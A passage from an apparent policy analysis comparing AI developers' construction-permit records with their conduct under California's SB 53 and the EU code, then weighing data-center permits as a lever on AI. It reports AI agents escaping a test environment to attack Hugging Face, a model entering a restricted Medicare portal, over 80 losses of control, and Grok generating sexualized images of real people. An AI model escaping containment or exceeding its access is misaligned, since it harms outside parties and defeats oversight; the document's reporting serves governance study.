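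The accounting studies give a rough idea of how much weight the turbines should get as evidence of how xAI would respond to AI rules. In Kedia and colleagues' data, the odds of SEC enforcement were about 1.25 times as high for companies with a poor record, and the EPA result implies a factor of about 1.5. Suppose, generously, that a company that is cost-minded about permits has a 60 percent chance of being cost-minded about AI rules, and that a company that is rule-abiding about permits has a 40 percent chance. If there is an 80 percent chance that xAI is cost-minded about permits, the chance that it is cost-minded about AI rules is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent. Raising the permit figure to 87.5 percent gives 57.5 percent. Even certainty that xAI was cost-minded in Southaven would raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

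The true link could be stronger than the measured correlations, because regulators miss many violations. This makes company records a noisy measure of attitude, which tends to weaken the correlations. Leadership also matters: Kedia and colleagues studied chief executives who had moved between companies and found that they helped carry a habit of noncompliance with them. Musk has led xAI through both the Memphis and Southaven disputes, and would presumably also make the final decision on how the company responds to AI rules.

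Environmental violations are also easier for outsiders to see than unreported safety tests on an AI model would be. Raghunandan notes that neighbors can notice an environmental violation, while only managers and the affected workers see wage theft. Unreported safety tests would be closer to wage theft. A company willing to run dozens of turbines in view of photographers might take larger risks when outsiders cannot see what it is doing.

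But a cost-minded company breaks only the rules that are more expensive to follow than to ignore. Waiting for an air permit would have delayed xAI by months, whereas publishing a safety document takes a developer little time or money. xAI's handling of the turbines is therefore a better guide to how it would respond to an AI rule that delayed a major release than to one that only required paperwork.

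## How do the same companies behave under rules on AI itself?

Developers have had legal duties over their most capable models since August 2025 in the European Union and since January 2026 in California. Their record under these laws is short, but it concerns AI directly, so it deserves more weight than anything inferred from the turbine cases. It also covers companies with different ties to the contested data centers. xAI built some of them; Anthropic, Google and Microsoft buy capacity from companies that built them; and OpenAI and Meta have no known permit violation.

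The evidence consists mostly of company documents, open investigations and accusations that the companies deny, with almost no official findings. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled that any of the six companies broke California's AI safety law or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets large developers write their own safety rules, then requires them to comply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to choose their methods and disclose their evidence, and government bodies then check their claims.

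A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the results of the risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, though a developer may include this in the system card or model card it already publishes. The law firm ZwillGen adds that developers must send the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and may not make materially false statements about those risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

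The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SpaceX's AI segment took in that much about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine is no more of a deterrent than the ones for air pollution.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show they meet binding duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework, send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. Much of this goes to the regulator rather than the public, so compliance is harder for outsiders to judge than in California. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Declining is not a violation, but Meta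 must still obey the AI Act.

### Frameworks and model reports

These companies differ little in whether they publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic's framework was comparatively detailed, but the institute wanted the company to reverse part of the latest version.

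xAI met this duty on time. In the framework it updated on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with the new law. xAI (2026) then issued a revised version in June. Such a document costs little to write, so publishing it reveals little about the company's motives.

It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) gave xAI and Anthropic the same rating, "published & substantially implemented", and ranked both above OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. That rating relied on the two companies' own answers to a survey. Two months earlier, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* had reported that xAI violated its policy almost immediately after publishing it. No regulator could have acted on that report, because SB 53 was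 not yet in force.

Developers vary more in whether and when they publish model reports. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one (Nolan, 2025). It said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, and it published a model card about six weeks later. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Publishing these reports was voluntary, and xAI's lapse was among the longer ones.

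xAI's reporting looked better once the law required it. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assessed misuse, loss of control, and the model's abilities in cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Its card for Grok 4.5 has a different emphasis. xAI wrote there that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities. That would not excuse xAI from publishing its risk assessments, but nobody with authority has said that it failed to.

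The most specific accusation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework promising to assign each new model a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested both models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks.

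OpenAI may win this argument if the state accepts the older policy as a substitute. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control, so at least one promised result would still be missing. The case doesn't fit the expectation that permit records predict conduct on AI, because OpenAI has no known permit violation. OpenAI also wrote the rule itself and could presumably have assigned the tiers without delaying a release by much.

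### Incidents and outside evaluators

OpenAI's agents also caused the best-documented incidents. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed this the same month. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that the company promised to conduct a forensic investigation with Hugging Face and strengthen safeguards for later tests. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding more information from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

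OpenAI was much slower to report an incident involving Australia's Medicare system. One of its research models entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and the company notified the government agency that runs the portal 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). The government may have caused some of the later delay, since emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show hold-ups in Canberra.

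How bad the 84 days look depends on when OpenAI found out about the access. If it knew in June, it withheld the news from a government for almost three months. If it found out only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack, the failure is still serious, but it suggests poor monitoring and control of its agents more than an unwillingness to report.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27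 of these incidents.

The attorney general says that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, but no judge has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI did give investigators the figure of more than 80, so it did not refuse entirely. The state served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued, and large companies often take longer than that to hand over documents.

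California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws because SB 53 did not cover the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. SB 53 generally requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI could have stayed silent about most of its 80 incidents without breaking that rule. Because so few incidents count, a company's record on mandatory incident reports is weak evidence of how it responds to oversight.

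Even the penalties in the new case are small relative to OpenAI's business. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or $400,000 in total if a court counts each of 80 incidents as one violation. The court could count many more, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. As in Southaven, the larger threat is a court order, since the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models.

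OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

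Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The arrangement is still better evidence of a company's attitude to oversight than a published framework, because it lets critics see things the company might prefer to hide. This evidence is somewhat weaker for OpenAI, which was already under investigation at the time and had good reason to look cooperative. No arrangement as extensive is publicly known at Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

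### How xAI and X answered regulators over Grok

xAI has had more dealings with regulators over Grok than over its turbines. Most of them concern X, the social network that belongs to the same group and has Grok built in. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, some of them children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualized images of children.

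The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok as a risk. The earliest report may predate Grok's launch in November 2023, but the later ones do not. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the assessments. In one report, X also rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December.

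X responded faster when a regulator asked for something specific. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days after the deadline. It tested X and Grok with its own accounts and found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography. When Ofcom raised this, X "implemented immediate changes", according to the regulator's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the investigation for the time being, without making a finding, and continued to examine how X handles illegal content.

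Several Asian governments went further and blocked access to Grok. Their bans were close to an order to stop, which xAI has not faced over its turbines. Interaksyon's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* reports that Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. The Philippines agreed to restore access after Grok's developer promised to remove its image-manipulation tools. The company made these concessions within weeks, but it had much to lose by refusing, and most companies in any industry would have done the same.

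Irish officials opened a privacy inquiry after the first restrictions, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said the people shown had not consented. A lack of staff may have been part of the problem. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

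This somewhat resembles what happened in Southaven. X left Grok out of its risk reports, and xAI left the number of turbines out of its first email to the Mississippi regulator. In both cases the group decided for itself how much the authorities needed to know about its activity, and changed its conduct or supplied details when someone asked. But the staff who write a social network's risk reports are probably not the ones who order turbines, so the resemblance would have to come from shared leadership or from habits common to many fast-growing companies.

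Ofcom concluded in February that xAI was outside its investigation because the UK's Online Safety Act gave the regulator little authority over images that people create with a standalone chatbot, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports. The UK case therefore tests how X runs a social network more than how xAI develops models.

Meta faces a similar platform case that has gone further. On 3 December, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements and had done too little about them. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still reply. Some of the scams used AI-generated images of public figures, but the case is about advertising and provides little evidence of how Meta trains or tests its models.

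### Contesting a law and ignoring one

A company can argue that an order is unlawful and still obey it until a court decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly over blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive. X asked an EU court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department, which had already intervened for xAI in the turbine lawsuit, applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Meanwhile, X gave the Commission a plan for complying, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

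xAI also sued California at the end of December 2025, in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that this would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. Whatever the merits, it raised the objection openly, days before the law took effect, and asked a judge to settle it.

A legal challenge like this is weak evidence of how a company treats oversight, because companies that follow the rules also go to court when they think a law is invalid. It is stronger evidence if the company disobeys the law while it waits for a ruling. xAI's conduct in Southaven falls between an open challenge and simple disregard, because it argued that it was exempt only after the NAACP sued, when it could have asked a court to confirm this before building.

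Lobbying is even less like a violation. Meta fought an earlier California safety bill in 2024 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups in 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). One of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and xAI took no public position. Support for a law is a good sign, but supporting a law is easier than complying with it, and a company that already publishes safety reports may welcome a law that makes its rivals do the same.

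### The two records side by side

The table covers only what is publicly known, and its permit column includes tenants and customers as well as operators.

| Company | Permit record | Frameworks and model reports | Incidents, inquiries and evaluators | Lawsuits and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Operator; disputed air violation and two stormwater notices | Framework on time for SB 53; Grok 4 report late | Open Grok inquiries; changes made on request | Sued over training-data law; X contests EU fine |
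| Anthropic | Tenant of xAI | Comparatively detailed framework | Broad access for METR | Supported SB 53 |
| OpenAI | No known violation | Accused of omitting promised risk tiers, which it denies | 84 days to notify Australia; sued by California; four outside assessors | No known suit against an AI law |
| Google | Tenant of xAI, site unclear | Framework published; one model card late in 2025 | Little public evidence | No known suit against an AI law |
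| Meta | No known violation | Framework published; unclear how far implemented | Preliminary EU finding on scam advertisements | Lobbied against state bills; declined EU code |
| Microsoft | Customer at Vineland, through Nebius | Signed EU code | Little public evidence | No known suit against an AI law |

Among these companies, xAI has the most similar records on construction permits and AI rules. It has open disputes in both areas and has repeatedly given authorities an incomplete account at first. The similarity is only partial, because xAI met the deadline for its framework and changed Grok when governments pressed it, while in Southaven no regulator pressed it to stop the turbines.

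OpenAI's permit record looks much better than xAI's, but California's allegations against OpenAI are at least as serious as anything a regulator has alleged over Grok. Anthropic shows the opposite pattern. It rented capacity from xAI while the turbine dispute was public, but it has one of the stronger records on AI oversight. Google and Microsoft have done too little publicly in either area to show whether a company's conduct on permits predicts its conduct under AI rules.

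Six companies are too few to establish a correlation between permit violations and conduct under AI rules. Only xAI has been accused of a permit violation as an operator, and it does not clearly rank last of the six on its conduct under AI rules. Even if it did, that would happen by chance one time in six, or about 17 percent of the time, if the two were unrelated. Researchers usually want a coincidence to be less likely than 5 percent, which would take more than 20 companies if only one were accused.

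Adding more companies would not solve everything, because their roles differ so much that a tenant, for example, has no air permit to violate. OpenAI's incidents involved agents with strong hacking skills, and xAI's worst trouble came from an image tool on a social network, which Anthropic doesn't run. Scrutiny also differs. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 80 incidents partly because a state investigated and the company reported that number to it. A developer that lost control of its agents just as often but faced no subpoena would look better in the table.

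A fairer test would follow developers that both build their own power plants and release frontier models, and compare how each responds to a regulator that can delay it. Of the companies here, only xAI is known to face such a regulator over power plant permits. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a model, so nobody has yet seen how any of the six would behave under an approval requirement, the kind of AI rule to which xAI's turbine case is supposed to be most relevant.

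## Can data center permits be used to govern AI developers?

People who want governments to use data center permits to restrain AI developers may mean any of three things. A regulator can enforce existing environmental law. It can try to attach conditions about AI to a permit, such as safety tests or protection against model theft. Or a government can temporarily stop issuing permits.

Enforcing existing law is the easiest option to defend and has the least to do with AI. If the NAACP wins in Southaven, xAI will probably have to get a permit and fit SCR to its turbines, and companies that wait for permits will be at less of a disadvantage to those that don't. But xAI could comply without changing how it trains or tests Grok. Using permits to make AI itself safer would require conditions or a pause, and supporters would need a reason to think that data centers are the right place to apply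 pressure.

### The argument from compute governance

The argument for using permits to govern AI developers usually comes from compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centers to influence who develops AI and how. Data and code are easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, gives three properties that make this equipment useful to a regulator: governments can detect large computing sites, keep companies from getting advanced chips, and measure computing power by the number of operations.

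Few companies can afford the largest AI data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that regulators would need to watch only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. It also says that a single training run could use 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people.

The turbine cases support the claim about visibility. Ansari lists infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centers by their heat, and the Southern Environmental Law Center and Floodlight used it on gas turbines with only a small aircraft or a drone.

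Data center permits also give officials one of their few chances to refuse a developer in advance, since neither California nor the EU requires approval before a model is released.

Developers also can't easily keep their permit files private. Ansari finds that rules tied to computing power in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves. An AI regulator could use the turbine inventory in Mississippi's agreed order to estimate a rough upper limit on the computing that the temporary turbines supported in any month, then compare it with what xAI reported. No law currently requires this comparison, but it would take little effort.

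Electricity shows how much computing a site can do, but not what the computing is for. Ansari points out that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm. Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centers whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

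Belfield's proposal also relies on chips more than on buildings. Governments would let a company accumulate large concentrations of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight, such as advance notice of training runs, risk assessments and audits of its data centers. Such a rule would apply to the developer wherever it builds, while an air permit or zoning approval applies only to a particular site. The argument for licensing chips is therefore only partly an argument for using permits, and it is weakest where it assumes that sites are slow to move. Buildings are slow to move, but xAI found a vacant factory and brought in its power plant on trailers.

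### What a permitting agency may demand

An agency can impose only the permit conditions its statute allows. The Clean Air Act lets residents raise "other appropriate considerations" at the hearing on a large new gas plant, so they could talk about AI. But the agency would still have no evident power to use the permit to limit anything except pollution.

Courts have kept the review narrow even on questions close to air quality. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld the permit for a power plant designed to burn coal from the mine next door. The court held that EPA did not have to consider cleaner coal from elsewhere because that would have meant redesigning the project. If an agency need not consider a different supply of coal, it probably could not require a different safety test for a chatbot.

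Zoning rests on a broader power to protect health, safety and welfare, so a city council might argue that a dangerous model threatens its residents as it does everyone else. But that threat is hard to link to the use of the land. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a city demanding land in return for a building permit must show that the demand is roughly proportional to the project's impact. In 2013 it extended the principle to demands for money. A city can therefore ask a data center's builder to pay for a sound wall or a new road. A demand to test the AI developer's models has no such connection to the project's impact, because the developer could run the same models in another state.

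A court might not apply *Dolan* to a demand for model tests, because the demand takes neither land nor money. The court would then ask whether state law lets a city use zoning for this purpose. Zoning laws govern the use of land, so the city would probably lose there too.

Environmental impact studies cover more than air permits do, but they also have limits. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would serve. The later use of a model is at least as remote from the data center where it was trained. States can write broader laws for their own agencies, and a state legislature could in principle make AI safety a condition of building a large data center, which would amount to an AI law enforced through permits.

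There is also the practical objection that air engineers and city planners do not know how to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. At most, a permit could require the developer to show a certificate from a body that knows how.

### AI conditions in a federal lease

A government has much more freedom when it owns the land. President Joe Biden used this freedom in an order he signed six days before leaving office, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners would get coordinated federal permitting. The aim was to finish the permits by the end of 2025 and have the data centers at full capacity two years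 later.

In return, the departments were to write terms about AI into the leases. A company would have to follow government security standards for everything at the site, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models developed, run or stored there. It would also have to disclose its investors and exclude any the departments rejected on national security grounds.

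The order also required the departments to consider a company's "experience in compliance with Federal, State, and local permits", among other factors, when choosing who could build. Officials could have weighed xAI's record in Memphis as part of this. A bad record would not have excluded a company, because it could offer other evidence that it was able to comply.

Biden's order did not specify what would happen if an evaluation found a model dangerous, and it gave the institute no power to stop a release. It also applied only to companies that wanted federal land, so a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land, as xAI had already done.

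Biden's order dealt better with a problem that affects any offer of faster permits in return for security. The whole country benefits if a model is harder to steal, but the neighbors bear the harm if the permit is faster because the review was less thorough. The order told the departments to favor sites where the air was not at risk of persistently failing national standards and where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than average. The companies also had to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

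President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for naming winners. No developer appears to have signed a lease on its terms. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of federal land. It added loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, including data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of load, and directed EPA to change its rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws to speed up permits. It contains no terms on model evaluations or the security of model weights.

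Agencies could still put such terms into individual leases, because Trump's order does not forbid it. The revocation took a single sentence, which shows how little protection an executive order gives. A new president would find it harder to undo a lease that a company has already signed, and harder still to undo a statute.

States and cities have a similar but smaller opportunity when they sell land, grant tax breaks or supply water under contract. According to the mayor of Memphis, xAI never asked for a tax break, so the city could not have used one for this purpose.

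### Pausing construction

New York became the first state with a statewide pause on data center permits on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. State environmental officials must hold applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until another state agency has studied the industry's effects on electricity, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The law firm also considers it unsettled whether a governor can suspend permits this way. A related white paper on connecting large users to the grid is due by 12 February 2027.

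New York's moratorium does not stop all data center projects. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a project can go ahead if the state had declared its application complete before 14 July, or if it needs only local approvals. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research are exempt. Because the order covers air permits, it is more likely to stop a project with its own gas plant than one that runs on grid power. The study does not cover AI safety, so a developer could meet all of New York's requirements without changing its models.

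New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill that would set the threshold at 20 megawatts, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and require a public hearing before any permit. The bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). Until she and the legislature settle the matter, a developer that designs a site for 49 megawatts can't be sure of avoiding the restrictions.

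According to Scientific American, at least 15 states have considered restrictions or pauses on data centers, and about half of the proposals have failed. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium in spring 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its pause through 30 September. Memphis council members also backed a temporary halt to new data centers in a first vote in August. The halt would not apply to xAI's power plant in Southaven, because Southaven is in Mississippi.

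Only the federal proposal ties construction directly to AI safeguards. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on several subjects. One would require the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before release. Others would protect workers' jobs and incomes, keep data centers from raising electricity bills, and let affected communities reject a project. The moratorium would end only when one of those laws expressly ended it.

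The pause would put as much pressure on Congress as on developers, because only Congress could lift it. Developers that now have little reason to want a strict AI law would need one to pass for the pause to end. But they might decide it was cheaper to lobby for repeal, or for a weak law that technically met the conditions.

Sanders calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in his office's statement *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop only construction and upgrades, so developers could keep training models in the data centers they already have. Those with the most capacity when the bill passed would be in the best position.

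Congress is unlikely to pass the AI data center moratorium bill. The Associated Press reported in March that it had little chance in either chamber, in a story carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, including Steve Cohen of Memphis, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

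The reason a state gives for a pause could decide whether the pause survives in court. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. A utility sued, arguing that federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because California had justified it by the cost and reliability of nuclear power, not the danger of radiation. If Congress ever reserved AI safety to the federal government in the same way, courts would probably uphold a pause like New York's but strike down an identical one that a state justified by the risks of AI.

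### Who can overrule a local decision

Local governments are often the quickest to impose a pause, but state legislatures can take that power away. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, which became law in 2025, exempts certified data centers and their power plants from county and city rules on zoning, noise and lighting, so a county there could not stop such a project with a pause like DeKalb's. The developer still needs state environmental permits, which leaves the decision with the state. This helps a developer whose support comes mainly from a governor, as xAI's did in Mississippi.

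Developers can avoid some county and state control by building on federal land. In a 1987 case about a mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court let California require a permit for environmental protection. It assumed, without deciding, that the state could not use land-use planning to forbid the mine. By that reasoning, a data center on leased federal land might be exempt from a local zoning pause but still need an air permit.

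The federal government has also moved against state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also asked for draft legislation to override many of them, but told the drafters to exempt state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. That exemption covers an ordinary pause or air permit, but it might not cover a permit with AI safety terms, because the Justice Department could treat that as an AI law.

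### Ways around the permit

Even a lawful condition or pause does little if the developer can avoid it. The simplest way to do that is to build where the rules are looser, as xAI did when it put a power plant in Mississippi after its Memphis project. New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting for grid connections in May 2026, and the state's pause does not stop those developers from building in Pennsylvania or Ohio.

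Defenders of permits can answer that the Clean Air Act applies in every state, and that Judge Brown has refused to let Mississippi interpret the federal rules its own way. That answer works for pollution because there is a common federal standard. There is no such standard for AI conditions or construction pauses, so a state that adopts them alone mostly just loses the project. A national pause would solve this problem within the US. Sanders's bill is also meant to solve it abroad, by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

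On-site generation lets a developer avoid long negotiations with a utility and a grid operator, which might otherwise delay the project or make it pay for upgrades. But the developer then needs a larger air permit, so influence shifts from the utility and grid operator to the air agency. The agency's influence depends on how much the project pollutes. Fuel cells like those Oracle now plans in New Mexico emit far less than turbines, and a data center that runs on nuclear or solar power needs hardly any air permitting.

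If AI conditions were attached to air permits, a developer could escape them by buying cleaner power. This would improve air quality, but it would be a serious flaw for AI governance because the conditions would still apply only to the developers with the dirtiest turbines, who are not necessarily those with the most dangerous models. A threshold based on computing capacity would avoid this problem, but the rule would then be unrelated to air quality.

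Officials may also be unwilling to use the power they have, especially where they are counting on a developer's investment and taxes, as in Mississippi. But revenue does not always decide the matter, since New York's governor paused large projects even though many developers wanted to build there. It probably helped that many of those projects were still only plans, so few people depended on their revenue yet. A pause is politically easiest and does the most good before a town has a data center.

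The federal government can override a state in some areas and refuse to enforce the law in others. It tried to do both over Southaven when it asked the court to end the NAACP's suit, partly on grounds of national security. Judge Brown's refusal means that citizens can, for now, enforce air pollution law against the president's wishes. This makes the air permit more durable than Biden's lease terms, which were cancelled with a signature. However, that durability depends on one trial judge's ruling, and the appeals court that would review it has been divided over citizen suits.

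Developers also sell computing power to one another. Anthropic already rents capacity in data centers whose permits are xAI's responsibility. If a state refused Anthropic permission to build, the company could rent from someone who had already built, and the state's conditions would apply to the data center's owner rather than to Anthropic. A wide enough pause on construction would still limit total capacity and raise its price for everyone. Permits are thus better suited to controlling how much computing capacity exists than who uses it, but safety conditions need to apply to the user.

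Data centers that are already running are even harder to govern through permits. New York has more than 130 of them, and the pause does not affect them unless they expand. A large source of air pollution must renew its federal operating permit at least every five years, which gives the agency a regular chance to check its emissions. But a renewal is a poor time to make new demands about AI, because by then the site has customers and may have been used for several generations of models.

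### Progress that needs little extra computing

The hardest problem for any rule based on buildings is that developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit on the size of a site allows more capable models each year. The limit also may not be strict to begin with. Belfield describes 10²⁶ training operations as a standard threshold for extra government scrutiny of a model.

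A site small enough to be exempt from New York's pause could train a model using 10²⁶ operations. SemiAnalysis's rental estimates imply about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, so 50 megawatts would power roughly 22,700 GPUs. If each completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of a recent chip's peak speed, together they would reach that total in 51 days. A site at the legislature's threshold of 20 megawatts would need a little over four months.

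This problem gets worse over time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) wrote that algorithmic efficiency was improving by around 400 percent a year. Because chips were also getting cheaper, he expected any expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. If that holds, a one-year pause would keep the largest new sites from opening, but existing and smaller sites would meanwhile catch up with the previous year's frontier. Belfield had already conceded the general point, writing that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

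Some AI progress happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways: developers can let a model spend longer on each question, give it tools and memory that turn it into an agent, or compress its abilities into a version that runs on ordinary computers. The first two still use data centers when many people use the model, so a rule about data center sites would cover some of that activity, but it would miss the third entirely.

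Supporters of compute governance can reasonably reply that limits on large sites would still slow a developer down. The final training run uses only a fraction of a developer's computing power. The developer also runs experiments, trains models that it discards and serves customers. Anthropic rents about 14 times as many GPUs from xAI as the 50-megawatt site in the example would hold, which it would be unlikely to do if they made no difference. But the limits would not prevent a developer from making a dangerous model, and nobody can tell from a building's size which of the developer's models is dangerous.

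Ball concludes that governments should regulate the company instead of the model, and that this should include how the company conducts research and the models it uses only internally. A permit is even further from this kind of regulation, because it covers one site and usually names a subsidiary.

### Changes to the design of permits

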